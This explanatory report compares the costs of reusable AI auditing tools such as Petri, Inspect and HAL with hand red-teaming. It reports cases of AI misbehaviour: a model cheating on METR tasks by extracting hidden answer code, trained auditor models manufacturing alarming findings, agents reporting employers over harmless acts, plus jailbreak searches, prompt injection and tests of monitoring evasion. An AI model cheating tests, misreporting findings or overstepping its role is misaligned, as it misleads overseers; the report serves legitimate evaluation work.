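# The economics of reusable AI auditing tools and of auditing each model separately

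## What is a reusable auditing tool, and how does it differ from auditing one model?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI model, or of its developer's safety practices, that produces a finding other people can rely on. A developer is a company that trains AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Auditors look for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, such as a model lying to its users, helping someone plan an attack, or working around the people who supervise it.

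In a hand audit, a team probes one model for weeks, writes up the results, and starts nearly from scratch on the next model. The alternative is to build a reusable tool, meaning software, a test set or a trained model that works on many models. The tool costs more at the start and less for each model after that. Whether it is worth building, and who should pay for it, depends a good deal on what each method involves.

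An evaluation is a test or set of tests run on a model, and an audit usually combines several evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from verification, which means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into a training run. It also defines "audit" more strictly than most people do, requiring that a frontier AI audit come from a third party with deep access to non-public information. By that definition, running a tool on a model over the public internet is never an audit, however good the tool is. It produces evaluations, and somebody still has to check the developer's claims and practices.

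Red-teaming is trying to make a model fail or misbehave in order to find its faults. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compares it to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. The bank has to decide which kinds of burglar it fears. A team imitating cat burglars would use lockpicks and rope, while a team planning to talk an employee into opening the door would use personnel files. Red-teamers call their description of the danger a threat model, and a team with the wrong equipment for the threat may give false reassurance.

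### Auditing one model by hand

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs a red-teaming campaign with outside experts. The company starts from its open questions about the model, picks people who could answer them, and chooses which version to give them. An early version without safeguards shows the underlying risks more clearly, but the findings may be obsolete by the time the product is released. The experts receive instructions and an interface, then write prompts and follow up on the answers. They record their findings in a set format that covers the exchange, the type of problem, how serious it is and how they judged that. At the end, someone combines the findings and, where possible, turns them into automated tests.

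Those automated tests can be reused after the campaign ends, but much of the other work has to be repeated for a new model. For GPT-4, OpenAI wanted people who knew about the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour. It needed a different team for the image generator DALL-E 3, because experience with misleading images and bias mattered more.

The hand audits now under way go deeper than this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers work by four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site on the narrower task of reviewing how well OpenAI's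 internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot. The team gets access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). It can also read selected internal evaluations, safety documents and many transcripts (full records of a model's inputs and outputs). OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request for further access. Transluce has editorial control of the final report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and the public version leaves out results on internal-only models. Almost none of this transfers to another developer. To do the same at Google DeepMind, a team would have to negotiate access again and learn a new set of internal tests.

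### Kinds of reusable tool

The simplest reusable tool is a test set, a fixed collection of tasks with a way of marking the answers. Cybench, for example, has 40 professional-level cybersecurity challenges, each hiding a "flag" that the model has to find and submit. Marking is easy because the flag is either right or wrong. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes running agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) through all 40 challenges ten times, for 400 attempts.

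A harness runs the tests. Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, divides every evaluation into three parts. A dataset holds the tasks, a solver puts them to the model in one step or many, and a scorer marks the result. The *Inspect* documentation gives examples of the same test run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. To switch models, the user installs the provider's package, supplies an access key and changes the model's name in the command. The institute says Inspect now comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

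CSET looked at 23 red-teaming tools and found a trade-off between convenience and flexibility. Ready-made test sets are easy to run, but they come with a fixed threat model and become outdated unless a developer keeps adding new attacks. A harness can serve many threat models, but testers have to supply their own data and write their own code.

AI agents that probe other models can follow up on an odd answer, which a test set or a list of prompts can't do. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is one example.

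Transcript-analysis tools exist because long conversations are hard to read through. Transluce's Docent lets a user ask for the main ways in which an agent failed, then groups the transcripts that show each one. It can also measure how common a behaviour is, once the user has turned a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed rubric that an AI judge can apply across the whole collection. Experts can label transcripts to inform the judge, according to Transluce's documentation.

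Other tools examine a model's internal workings. A language model computes with millions of small units called neurons, and in 2024 Transluce trained a small model to describe what makes a given neuron fire. To test a description, another model uses it to predict when the neuron will fire, and the prediction is compared with the neuron's actual activity. The small model's descriptions did better on this test than those from GPT-4, a far larger general-purpose model. Researchers used the descriptions to investigate why many models wrongly rank 9.11 above 9.8. The method can be reused on a new model, but it has to produce new descriptions because the neurons are different. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a closed developer may not give.

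### How Petri works

An audit with Petri begins when a person writes a seed instruction, a short paragraph in ordinary language about a situation worth testing. *Petri Concepts*, a guide from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops the tool, follows one seed through the whole audit. In that seed, a user who is unaware that they are at the start of a manic episode tries to get the AI to go along with destructive plans.

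An AI model called the auditor builds a scene from the seed. It writes the standing instructions that the model under test, the target, will receive. If the scene needs tools, such as an email account, the auditor declares them and makes up their results, so no real code runs. Then it sends an opening message, in the example from a user who has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account tonight and drive to Nevada. The auditor reads each reply from the target and writes the next message, for up to 30 turns by default.

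The auditor can also rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try a different approach. Suppose the target answers that these look like warning signs and that the user should talk to someone trusted first. The auditor can go back and try something softer, leaving out the savings and asking for help with a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor keeps a record of the abandoned branch, and it keeps all of it. This tests whether the target's caution survives a change of wording.

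Finally, a third model, the judge, reads the whole transcript and gives a score from 1 to 10 on each of several dimensions, with a written justification that cites particular messages. In Meridian Labs' example, the target gets 6 for unprompted sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user without being asked to) and 1 for evaluation awareness (recognizing that it is probably being tested). The judge also scores the audit itself on whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario, whether the conversation repeated itself, and how plausible it all looked. Meridian Labs advises checking these scores before trusting the others.

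When Anthropic launched Petri, it compared using the tool with auditing by hand. A researcher working by hand has to build the environment (fake emails, documents, tools), run the models in it, read the transcripts and aggregate the results. Petri automates those four steps. The researcher still comes up with the hypothesis, designs the scenario and revises it afterwards.

In the first public test, in October 2025, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models. The seeds covered deception, sycophancy, power-seeking, self-preservation and several other behaviours. On an overall measure of misaligned behaviour from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best at about 0.15, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were among the worst, at 0.42 to 0.44.

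That ranking deserves some caution, partly because Anthropic made both the tool and the top-ranked model. Sonnet 4.5 also tended to speculate about whether it was in a test, which may have improved its behaviour. Anthropic described the exercise as very provisional and said that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many edge cases.

The individual transcripts were arguably more interesting than the average scores for misaligned behaviour, because they showed specific behaviour that the averages could not. Some models, acting as agents inside fictional companies, tried to report their employers for wrongdoing, sometimes even when the "wrongdoing" was dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy.

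Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181 and used two auditor models and three judges, which produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores for every target. A full run with the current version typically takes a few hours, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Anthropic has reused Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

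### Tools that need people, and people who need tools

Hand audits and reusable tools are two ends of a range, as Petri's seeds illustrate. The Petri 2.0 team spent most of its seed-writing time brainstorming situations in which a model might go wrong. It then tried rough drafts on a few models, read the transcripts and rewrote the seeds wherever the auditor had behaved implausibly.

People are also needed to interpret results. In the Cybench example from Dubois and colleagues' guide, scores were unexpectedly low. Somebody read a sample of transcripts and found that the agent had sometimes declined key steps as "too dangerous", so the low scores partly reflected refusals rather than a lack of skill. A program that searched for words like "dangerous" and "sorry" missed clear refusals, because models phrase them in many ways and the phrasing differs between model generations. The next step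 was a more sophisticated scanner, and the guide recommends validating such scanners against human judgement.

AI auditors also need watching because training can teach them to produce misleading findings. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to investigate other models and rewarded it for what it found. Under their first reward schemes, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Researchers had to look at the output to notice the problem. A better scheme, which compared pairs of investigations and included harmless targets, kept false alarms low.

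Investigations of a single model or incident also use reusable tools. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a hack by a swarm of AI agents, which had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormous. The small team had AI do much of the reading and finished with doubts about how far to trust the results. Transluce may also use some of its own tools inside OpenAI. Hardly anyone now audits a large model purely by hand, so the practical question is how much of the work can be reused for the next model.

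### Fixed costs and free-riding

An example from outside AI shows the costs involved. In a block of forty flats, each with the same unreliable boiler, the residents can pay a plumber for every repair, or one of them can spend two weekends working out the fault and writing a repair guide. The two weekends are a fixed cost, the same whether the guide is used in one flat or all forty. The hour that each further repair takes with the guide is the marginal cost. If some flats have a slightly different boiler, someone has to work out what changes, and that part of the marginal cost is the adaptation cost.

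Suppose the author pins the guide up in the hallway. One neighbour can read it without leaving less for the next, and it is hard to stop residents who contributed nothing from using it. Economists call a thing with both properties a public good. Everyone in the block would rather somebody else gave up the weekends to write it. Benefiting from the guide without contributing is free-riding, and if all forty residents wait for someone else to write it, the guide never gets written and they keep calling the plumber.

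The plumber's visit is like the hand audit, and the guide is like the tool. The comparison fits open-source tools like Inspect and Petri well because anyone can download them, although whoever runs Petri still pays for the AI models it uses. It fits less well when a developer keeps a tool in house and can prevent everyone else from using it.

Four kinds of organisation might pay for the guide: developers, third-party auditors, hubs and governments. Developers already test their own models and report the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a release. Third-party auditors, such as METR and Apollo Research, examine models that they don't build and are not owned or run by the developer. A hub, such as Meridian Labs, hosts tools, models or results for many users. Governments test models before release through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which also built Inspect,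 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing has found safety problems that developers then fixed. More than one organisation can pay for a single audit. During Transluce's six weeks on site at OpenAI, OpenAI covers the computing, devices and desks, but Transluce takes no money from OpenAI and has to fund its staff's wages from elsewhere.

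## What do building a tool, running it and red-teaming a model by hand each cost?

The cost of running a test on a model is much easier to find than the cost of people's time. Developers charge by the token (a word or part of a word) and software counts the tokens, so anyone can calculate the bill. Auditors often publish how long they had with a model and occasionally how many people took part, but seldom what the work cost.

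Comparing reusable tools with separate audits requires an estimate of what skilled work costs. We assume that a specialist costs an employer between $150,000 and $300,000 a year, including overheads, though this is not a published rate. A week's work therefore costs roughly $3,000 to $6,000, and a month's work $12,500 to $25,000.

### Building a tool

Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, has written that METR often spends person-months of work on a single evaluation suite (a set of related tests). Six person-months, for instance, would cost $75,000 to $150,000 at the assumed rates. Steinhardt attributes the labour to having people attempt the tasks, running many trials, and reading the results to see why agents succeed or fail. People only have to attempt the tasks once, but the trials and the reading must be repeated for every new model. The person-months therefore include both fixed and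 marginal costs, and Steinhardt doesn't say how much of each.

Evaluators call the human results a human baseline, and a model's score means little without one. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 41% on one test of correcting errors in laboratory procedures and 48% on another. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a strong expert would score 54% on the first test and 36% on the second.

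Baselines like these take a lot of expert time. For the test on which Astra fell short, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The other test, TroubleshootingBench, needed new questions as well, because published procedures may be in a model's training data. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used in their own labs and changed several steps of any that came from a publication. They then invented three realistic mistakes for each procedure, for a total of 156 questions. Independent experts reviewed the questions, and 12 people with PhDs took the test.

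RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, allows a rough estimate in dollars. It has seven tasks with a limit of eight hours each. Human experts made 71 attempts to set a baseline, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. If every attempt ran to the limit, the experts spent 568 hours, or about 14 working weeks, which would cost roughly $40,000 to $85,000. Each attempt uses one to six H100s, powerful Nvidia chips that Hugging Face prices at $2.50 an hour each, so the chips for all 71 attempts would cost less than $9,000. These figures don't include the cost of designing the tasks.

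Someone has to decide which dangers to ask about before anyone writes a question. OpenAI brought together 25 virologists, biosecurity specialists and other researchers for two days to discuss the obstacles an expert would face in creating a new biological weapon, and which tests would track them. That is 50 person-days, or $30,000 to $60,000 at the assumed rates. People that senior may well charge more, or they may take part for free.

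Some of the material used to build tests has no obvious price. OpenAI tested Astra on unpublished experiments, so that the model couldn't have seen the answers. One company supplied measurements of 411 variants of a human protein, and scientists elsewhere had already sequenced evolving viruses every day for 30 days. Commissioning that virus experiment from scratch would presumably cost far more than writing questions. An outside auditor would struggle to build another of OpenAI's tests at any price, because it consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, each of which took experienced staff hours or days to fix.

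Engineering is the other large cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, runs AI agents through many benchmarks (standard tests) and compares their scores and costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before HAL and takes hours with it. To make this possible, the team wrote its own system for starting, managing and shutting down hundreds of rented computers, and fixed bugs in the outside software that HAL relies on. When OpenAI withdrew a setting from two of its models, several agents stopped working and the team had to repair them. HAL's well-known $40,000 figure covers computing but not the time of the paper's 31 authors.

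Even copying an existing test into a shared format takes weeks. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe their first eight months maintaining Inspect Evals, which then held just over 70 ready-made tests for the UK AI Security Institute's harness. Volunteers do part of the work in five-week groups, with one project manager for every five or ten engineers. They spend a week on training, write a plan for review, build the test and check a partner's version.

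A copied test has to give results within 5% of the published ones. Often it doesn't, because the original researchers left out a setting, and someone has to investigate. To save money, contributors often check only a sample, spending at most $100 or using 10–20% of the questions. The UK AI Security Institute funded development and maintenance, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers. No budget includes the weeks the volunteers worked, so the collection looks cheaper than it was.

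Occasionally, nearly all of a tool's cost is the computing done at the start. NAS-Bench-101, which researchers use to compare methods of designing neural networks automatically, is an extreme case. It is a huge table of results from networks trained in advance, which took the equivalent of one Google AI chip running for more than 100 years, according to Hugging Face. Researchers can now look up those results, whereas without the table each comparison would take between one hour and more than 100 hours on a graphics chip. Auditors can't do the same with a new model, because nobody can look up how it behaves before running it.

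Training an AI auditor is a more realistic way to use computing up front. Dollar figures for that training are scarce, but Transluce's budget shows roughly what it costs to run an organisation that builds auditing tools. In a fundraising appeal from around the end of 2025, Transluce set a target of $11 million for the year. It planned to put 60% ($6.6 million) into scaling up its existing research by hiring engineers, setting up an infrastructure team and expanding its computing budget tenfold. Another 15% ($1.65 million) would go towards using its methods to examine new models and urgent public concerns such as manipulation and mental health.

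Under those plans, Transluce would spend about four dollars on research and tools for every dollar on applying them. These are planned amounts rather than recorded spending. They also don't show what any one tool costs, because the appeal doesn't split the money between Docent, AI investigators, neuron descriptions and other projects.

### Running a tool once

HAL provides the best public data on running costs. Kapoor and colleagues recorded 21,730 task attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The computing cost about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt and about $500 to run one model on one benchmark. Hundreds of machines worked in parallel, so evaluations that could have taken weeks took hours. At the assumed rates, $40,000 would pay for about two or three months of one specialist's time.

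Costs vary widely around the average. One run of GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches and reasoning, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, according to Hugging Face. Part of the difference comes from the model's price. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10.

The rest comes largely from the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, one scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another with GPT-5 cost $171 and completed 42%. Letting a model reason for longer lowered accuracy in most of the HAL comparisons. An auditor who wants to know the most a model can do may have to pay to test it in several set-ups.

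PaperBench is among the most expensive tests. It asks an agent to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and one run costs about $9,500. Most of that pays for the agent's tokens, at about $400 a paper with o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. An AI judge then marks the work against 8,316 criteria, for $66 a paper, and renting chips for the experiments adds a few hundred dollars in total. Many groups could not afford the full test, so OpenAI also made a version that costs about $4,200 and judges the code without running it.

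Developers run their own tools on a much larger scale. OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. These are tricks that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI counts in hours on an Nvidia A100, which falls between two chips that Hugging Face rents for $1.50 and $2.50 an hour. At those prices, the searches would cost about $1 million to $1.8 million, though OpenAI may well pay less than the rental price.

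For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported about 200,000 chip-hours, or $300,000 to $500,000 on the same assumption. The figure covers one measured portion of the automated red-teaming and leaves out the computing that the attacking models used. The newer attackers also get more done with the same amount of computing, so the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI tried less hard.

### Running it eight times

The $40,000 for HAL paid for a single pass through the tests, but agents don't behave the same way every time. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent's score can drop from 60% on one run to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight runs, according to Hugging Face. If the agent had an independent 60% chance of success on every task each time, it would succeed eight times in a row on only 1.7% of tasks (0.6⁸). The actual 25% suggests that it handles some tasks reliably and gets through others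 by luck, and a single run isn't enough to tell which are which.

Eight runs cost about eight times as much as one because each run repeats every task. That raises the cost of HAL from $40,000 to about $320,000 and of PaperBench from $9,500 to about $76,000 for a single agent. The HAL team has paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

Eight is a convention, and some tests need fewer repeats. For question-and-answer tests, Abbas and colleagues use a rule from Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic. They pick 100 questions at random, run the model ten times on each, and compare two quantities. The noise is how much the score on a single question varies from run to run, averaged over the questions. The spread is how much the average scores differ between questions. Repeating the test reduces the noise but not the spread, so the number of runs, K, is large enough once

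E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

where E[σᵢ²] is the noise, Var(x̄) is the spread and ≪ means "is much smaller than".

Suppose a model passes half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The noise in a single run is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Each question's average score is 0.4 above or below the overall mean of 0.5, so the spread is 0.4² = 0.16. With one run, the noise is more than half the spread. Averaging eight runs reduces it to about 0.011, or 7% of the spread, and further runs add little.

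This rule suits somebody who wants an accurate average. An auditor may instead want to know whether a model ever does something dangerous, and that can take many more runs. If a model misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, there is a 92% chance that eight runs will show no misbehavior.

### Making a test shorter

Static tests, in which a model simply answers questions, can be made much cheaper by asking fewer questions. HELM, a large collection of such tests from Stanford, cost about $100,000 for 30 models in 2022. Researchers later found that they could have ranked the models almost identically with a hundredth or even a two-hundredth of the computing. Another team cut MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. According to Hugging Face, the differences between models often show up in a small share of the questions, so most of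 the others can be dropped.

Agent tests are much harder to shorten. The best method that Hugging Face describes keeps only the tasks that agents have passed 30% to 70% of the time, which reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Agent tests also have fewer tasks to cut. PaperBench has 20 papers, and the version of the programming benchmark SWE-bench that HAL uses has 50 tasks. Each attempt is long, expensive and partly a matter of luck, so removing even one task loses a good deal of information. No general shortcut exists for tests in which the agent has to train a model.

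These savings don't cover the cost of repeating the tests. If the method worked equally well across all of HAL, it would cut the $40,000 bill to between $11,000 and $20,000. Running the remaining tests eight times would cost about $90,000 to $160,000, at least twice the original bill.

Short tests may also leave out questions that an auditor needs. The 100-fold and 200-fold savings preserve the ranking of the models, which is enough for a leaderboard, but an audit may depend on one unusual question that draws out a dangerous answer and may contribute nothing to the ranking. Abbas and colleagues similarly note that checking a copied test on a random sample can miss rare but important cases.

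### Falling prices and steady bills

AI is getting cheaper quickly, which should make testing it cheaper too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) examined whether testing costs have fallen. They multiplied token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on three tests: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software).

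The price of reaching any given score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. Yet the typical cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose, and the cost of testing the top-scoring model grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models are larger and write far more reasoning before they answer. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the best model still costs ten times as much to test.

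This is bad for auditors in particular because they have to test the new model, while a business can wait a year and buy the same ability for much less. A tool is "cheap to run" only relative to something else, such as the hand audit it replaces or the developer's budget.

Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is limited to 21 price points for SWE-bench Verified and a handful of record-holding models for each test. It also leaves out the newer agent benchmarks, which they describe as becoming prohibitively expensive. But the latest models don't always use more tokens. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, estimated that each solved challenge cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. Astra solved many more challenges, though, so the total bill may not have fallen nearly as much.

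### Making sense of the results

Token bills also leave out the cost of paying people to interpret the results. METR (2026) ran its existing suite of software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

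METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. To judge whether the model was dangerously capable, it relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. METR did not have to build new tasks because the suite already existed, but somebody still had to find the cheating, decide how to treat it and look for other evidence. That work is part of the marginal cost of a reusable tool, and it may grow as models get better at gaming tests.

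Mistakes in the tool can also waste money. After paying for the runs, Kapoor and colleagues found that test data had leaked into one of their customer-service agents, and they had to throw away its results.

### Red-teaming by hand

Public figures for hand audits are usually durations. The blogger miclchen compiled those published by developers and evaluators in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using Claude for the research and spot-checking the results. METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks in 2025 and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two, and it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. The UK AI Security Institute had eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. All of these audits were shorter than the minimum of 20 business days that is appropriate in most cases under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose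 AI.

How much an auditor can do in a week depends heavily on what it has already built. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. In those eight days it ran both through its existing tests of expert knowledge and practical tasks, and compared the results with those of other leading models. Apollo Research had a similarly short time with Claude Opus 4.6 and gave no formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. SecureBio's eight days were therefore only the last stage of an audit that also depended on years of writing questions.

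To estimate labour from a project's duration, we also need to know how many people worked on it and how much of their time they gave. Microsoft's AI Red Team assigned more than 70 experts to GPT-5 over several weeks, according to miclchen's list. For 70 people, that would be 28 person-weeks if each contributed two days, or 210 if all worked full time for three weeks. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so this was not an independent audit.

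The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. A few months later, four private red-teaming firms attacked GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The two exercises were not identical, but they suggest that the price per discovery would vary widely between models, even if the price per day stayed the same.

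According to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI has also opened a bug bounty to selected researchers who submit universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5. Red-teamers hired by the day are paid whether or not they find anything, but a bounty hunter who spends a month on an attack that doesn't work is normally paid nothing. The total paid out in bounties will therefore understate the labour that went into the search.

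The deepest investigations take longer and mix several methods. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence, which included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they use and monitor their agents. One researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI to test whether the company's monitoring software would detect this. METR doesn't report what the work cost. It also charged the companies nothing, because it accepts no payment for such work and companies contribute only access and tokens.

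Apollo Research's current project at OpenAI is easier to price because the team's size and the project's duration are public. Six people for four months is 24 person-months, or $300,000 to $600,000 at the assumed rates. This estimate assumes that all six work full time, and it leaves out travel, computing and the hours that OpenAI's own staff spend helping them. Even the low end is more than seven times what it cost to run all of HAL once.

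Computing is replacing some of the work that experts used to do by hand. In one test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's security specialists gave the model a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and up to 64 AI assistants. The specialists supervised for safety and checked the results, but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack. The specialists then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public version. Without their check, OpenAI would have reported a result against a weaker target than it intended.

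### The costs in dollars

The estimates assume that each specialist costs $150,000 to $300,000 a year and that OpenAI's chips cost $1.50 to $2.50 an hour.

| Kind of cost | Example | Amount | Basis | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | One person-month on an evaluation suite | $12,500–$25,000 | Estimate | Computing |
| Building | Human baseline for RE-Bench | $40,000–$85,000 | Estimate, from 71 attempts of up to eight hours | Designing the tasks; computing |
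| Building | Transluce's whole programme for a year | $11 million | Published fundraising target | Any split between tools |
| Running | GAIA, one agent, once | $7.80–$2,829 | Published by Hugging Face | Staff time |
| Running | PaperBench, one agent, once | About $9,500 | Published by Hugging Face | Staff time |
| Running | HAL, nine models on nine benchmarks, once | About $40,000 | Published by Kapoor and colleagues | Staff time |
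| Running | The same, eight times | About $320,000 | Estimate by Hugging Face | Staff time |
| Running | Automated jailbreak search on GPT-5.6 | $1 million–$1.8 million | Estimate, from 700,000 chip-hours | Staff time |
| By hand | METR on GPT-5, three weeks | No dollar figure | Published duration | Number of staff |
| By hand | Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | $300,000–$600,000 | Estimate | Computing; OpenAI's staff time |

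## How many models must a tool cover before it is cheaper?

A reusable tool becomes cheaper than hand audits once the savings on each model add up to more than the tool cost to build and maintain. The break-even number is the number of models this takes. It depends on six quantities, shown here with hypothetical values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Fixed cost of building the tool | $2 million |
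| U | Upkeep for one year, such as repairs and new tasks | $0.5 million |
| T | Number of years the tool stays in use | 2 |
| h | Cost of auditing one model by hand | $300,000 |
| m | Cost of running the tool on one model | $50,000 |
| a | Cost of adapting the tool to one model | $20,000 |

Auditing N models by hand costs Nh. Doing it with the tool costs F + UT, which is the same for any number of models, plus m + a for each model. The tool is cheaper when

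F + UT + N(m + a) < Nh

Subtracting N(m + a) from both sides and dividing by h − m − a gives

N > (F + UT) / (h − m − a)

The number of models at which the tool breaks even is its fixed cost divided by the saving on each model. If the saving is zero or negative, the tool never recovers its fixed cost.

### A worked example

With the values in the table, building the tool and maintaining it for two years costs $3 million, and using it saves $230,000 per model. Dividing $3 million by $230,000 gives 13.04, so the tool becomes cheaper than hand audits at the 14th model. Auditing 13 models costs $3.91 million with the tool and $3.9 million by hand. Auditing 14 costs $3.98 million with the tool and $4.2 million by hand.

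That assumes nobody has to investigate the tool's findings. If each model still needs $150,000 of expert follow-up, the saving falls to $80,000 and the tool becomes cheaper than separate audits only from the 38th model. Follow-up matters more here than the cost of building the tool. If the tool cost $4 million to build but needed no follow-up, it would be cheaper from the 22nd model.

The tool also has to cover these models while it still works. Over two years, 14 models means seven a year and 38 means 19 a year. That is a lot for one developer but less so for several sharing a tool. Upkeep also sets a minimum number of models per year. At two models a year, the tool saves $460,000 annually but costs $500,000 to maintain, so it would never pay for itself. With expert follow-up, even six models a year would be too few.

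Organisations that spend little on hand audits save little by replacing them. A one-week audit by three people costs $9,000 to $18,000 at the rates assumed earlier, well below the $70,000 it takes to adapt and run the tool in the example. *Maintenance of Automated Test Suites in Industry* (2016) found the same pattern in ordinary software testing, where scripts that operate a program's screens took longer to pay for themselves if the company had been spending less time on manual testing.

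### When the two methods find different faults

The formula so far treats a hand audit and a run of the tool as equally good. If one of them misses more faults, the comparison should include the expected cost of those misses. Let q be the chance that a model has a serious fault, and L the loss if nobody finds it before release. A hand audit finds the fault with probability d_h and the tool finds it with probability d_t. The expected loss per model is then qL(1 − d_h) for the hand audit and qL(1 − d_t) for the tool, and the condition becomes

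N > (F + UT) / (h − m − a − qL(d_h − d_t))

Suppose, again for illustration, that one model in ten has a serious fault, a missed fault costs $10 million, a hand audit finds 80% of these faults and the tool finds 50%. The hand audit costs $300,000 plus $200,000 in expected losses from missed faults, or $500,000 per model. The tool costs $70,000 to adapt and run, plus $500,000 in expected losses, or $570,000. The tool therefore costs $70,000 more per model, even if somebody else builds and maintains it for free.

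The result depends heavily on L, the cost of a missed fault. If L is $1 million, the same tool becomes cheaper from the 16th model. If L is above about $7.7 million, the tool never becomes cheaper. Nobody has a reliable figure for the damage from a model that deceives its users or helps someone plan an attack, and a single average doesn't show whether the damage comes from a hundred embarrassing answers or one catastrophe.

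A tool can also find more faults than the people it replaces. If it found 90% of faults and the hand audit 80%, it would become cheaper at the 10th model instead of the 14th. d_h and d_t are hard to measure because nobody knows how many faults a model has. Researchers can instead give people and tools the same task and count their successes.

### GPT-Red and human red-teamers

In July 2026, OpenAI published a comparison of human red-teamers with GPT-Red, an AI model it had trained to attack other models, mainly through prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material such as an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it does something its user never asked for. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026).

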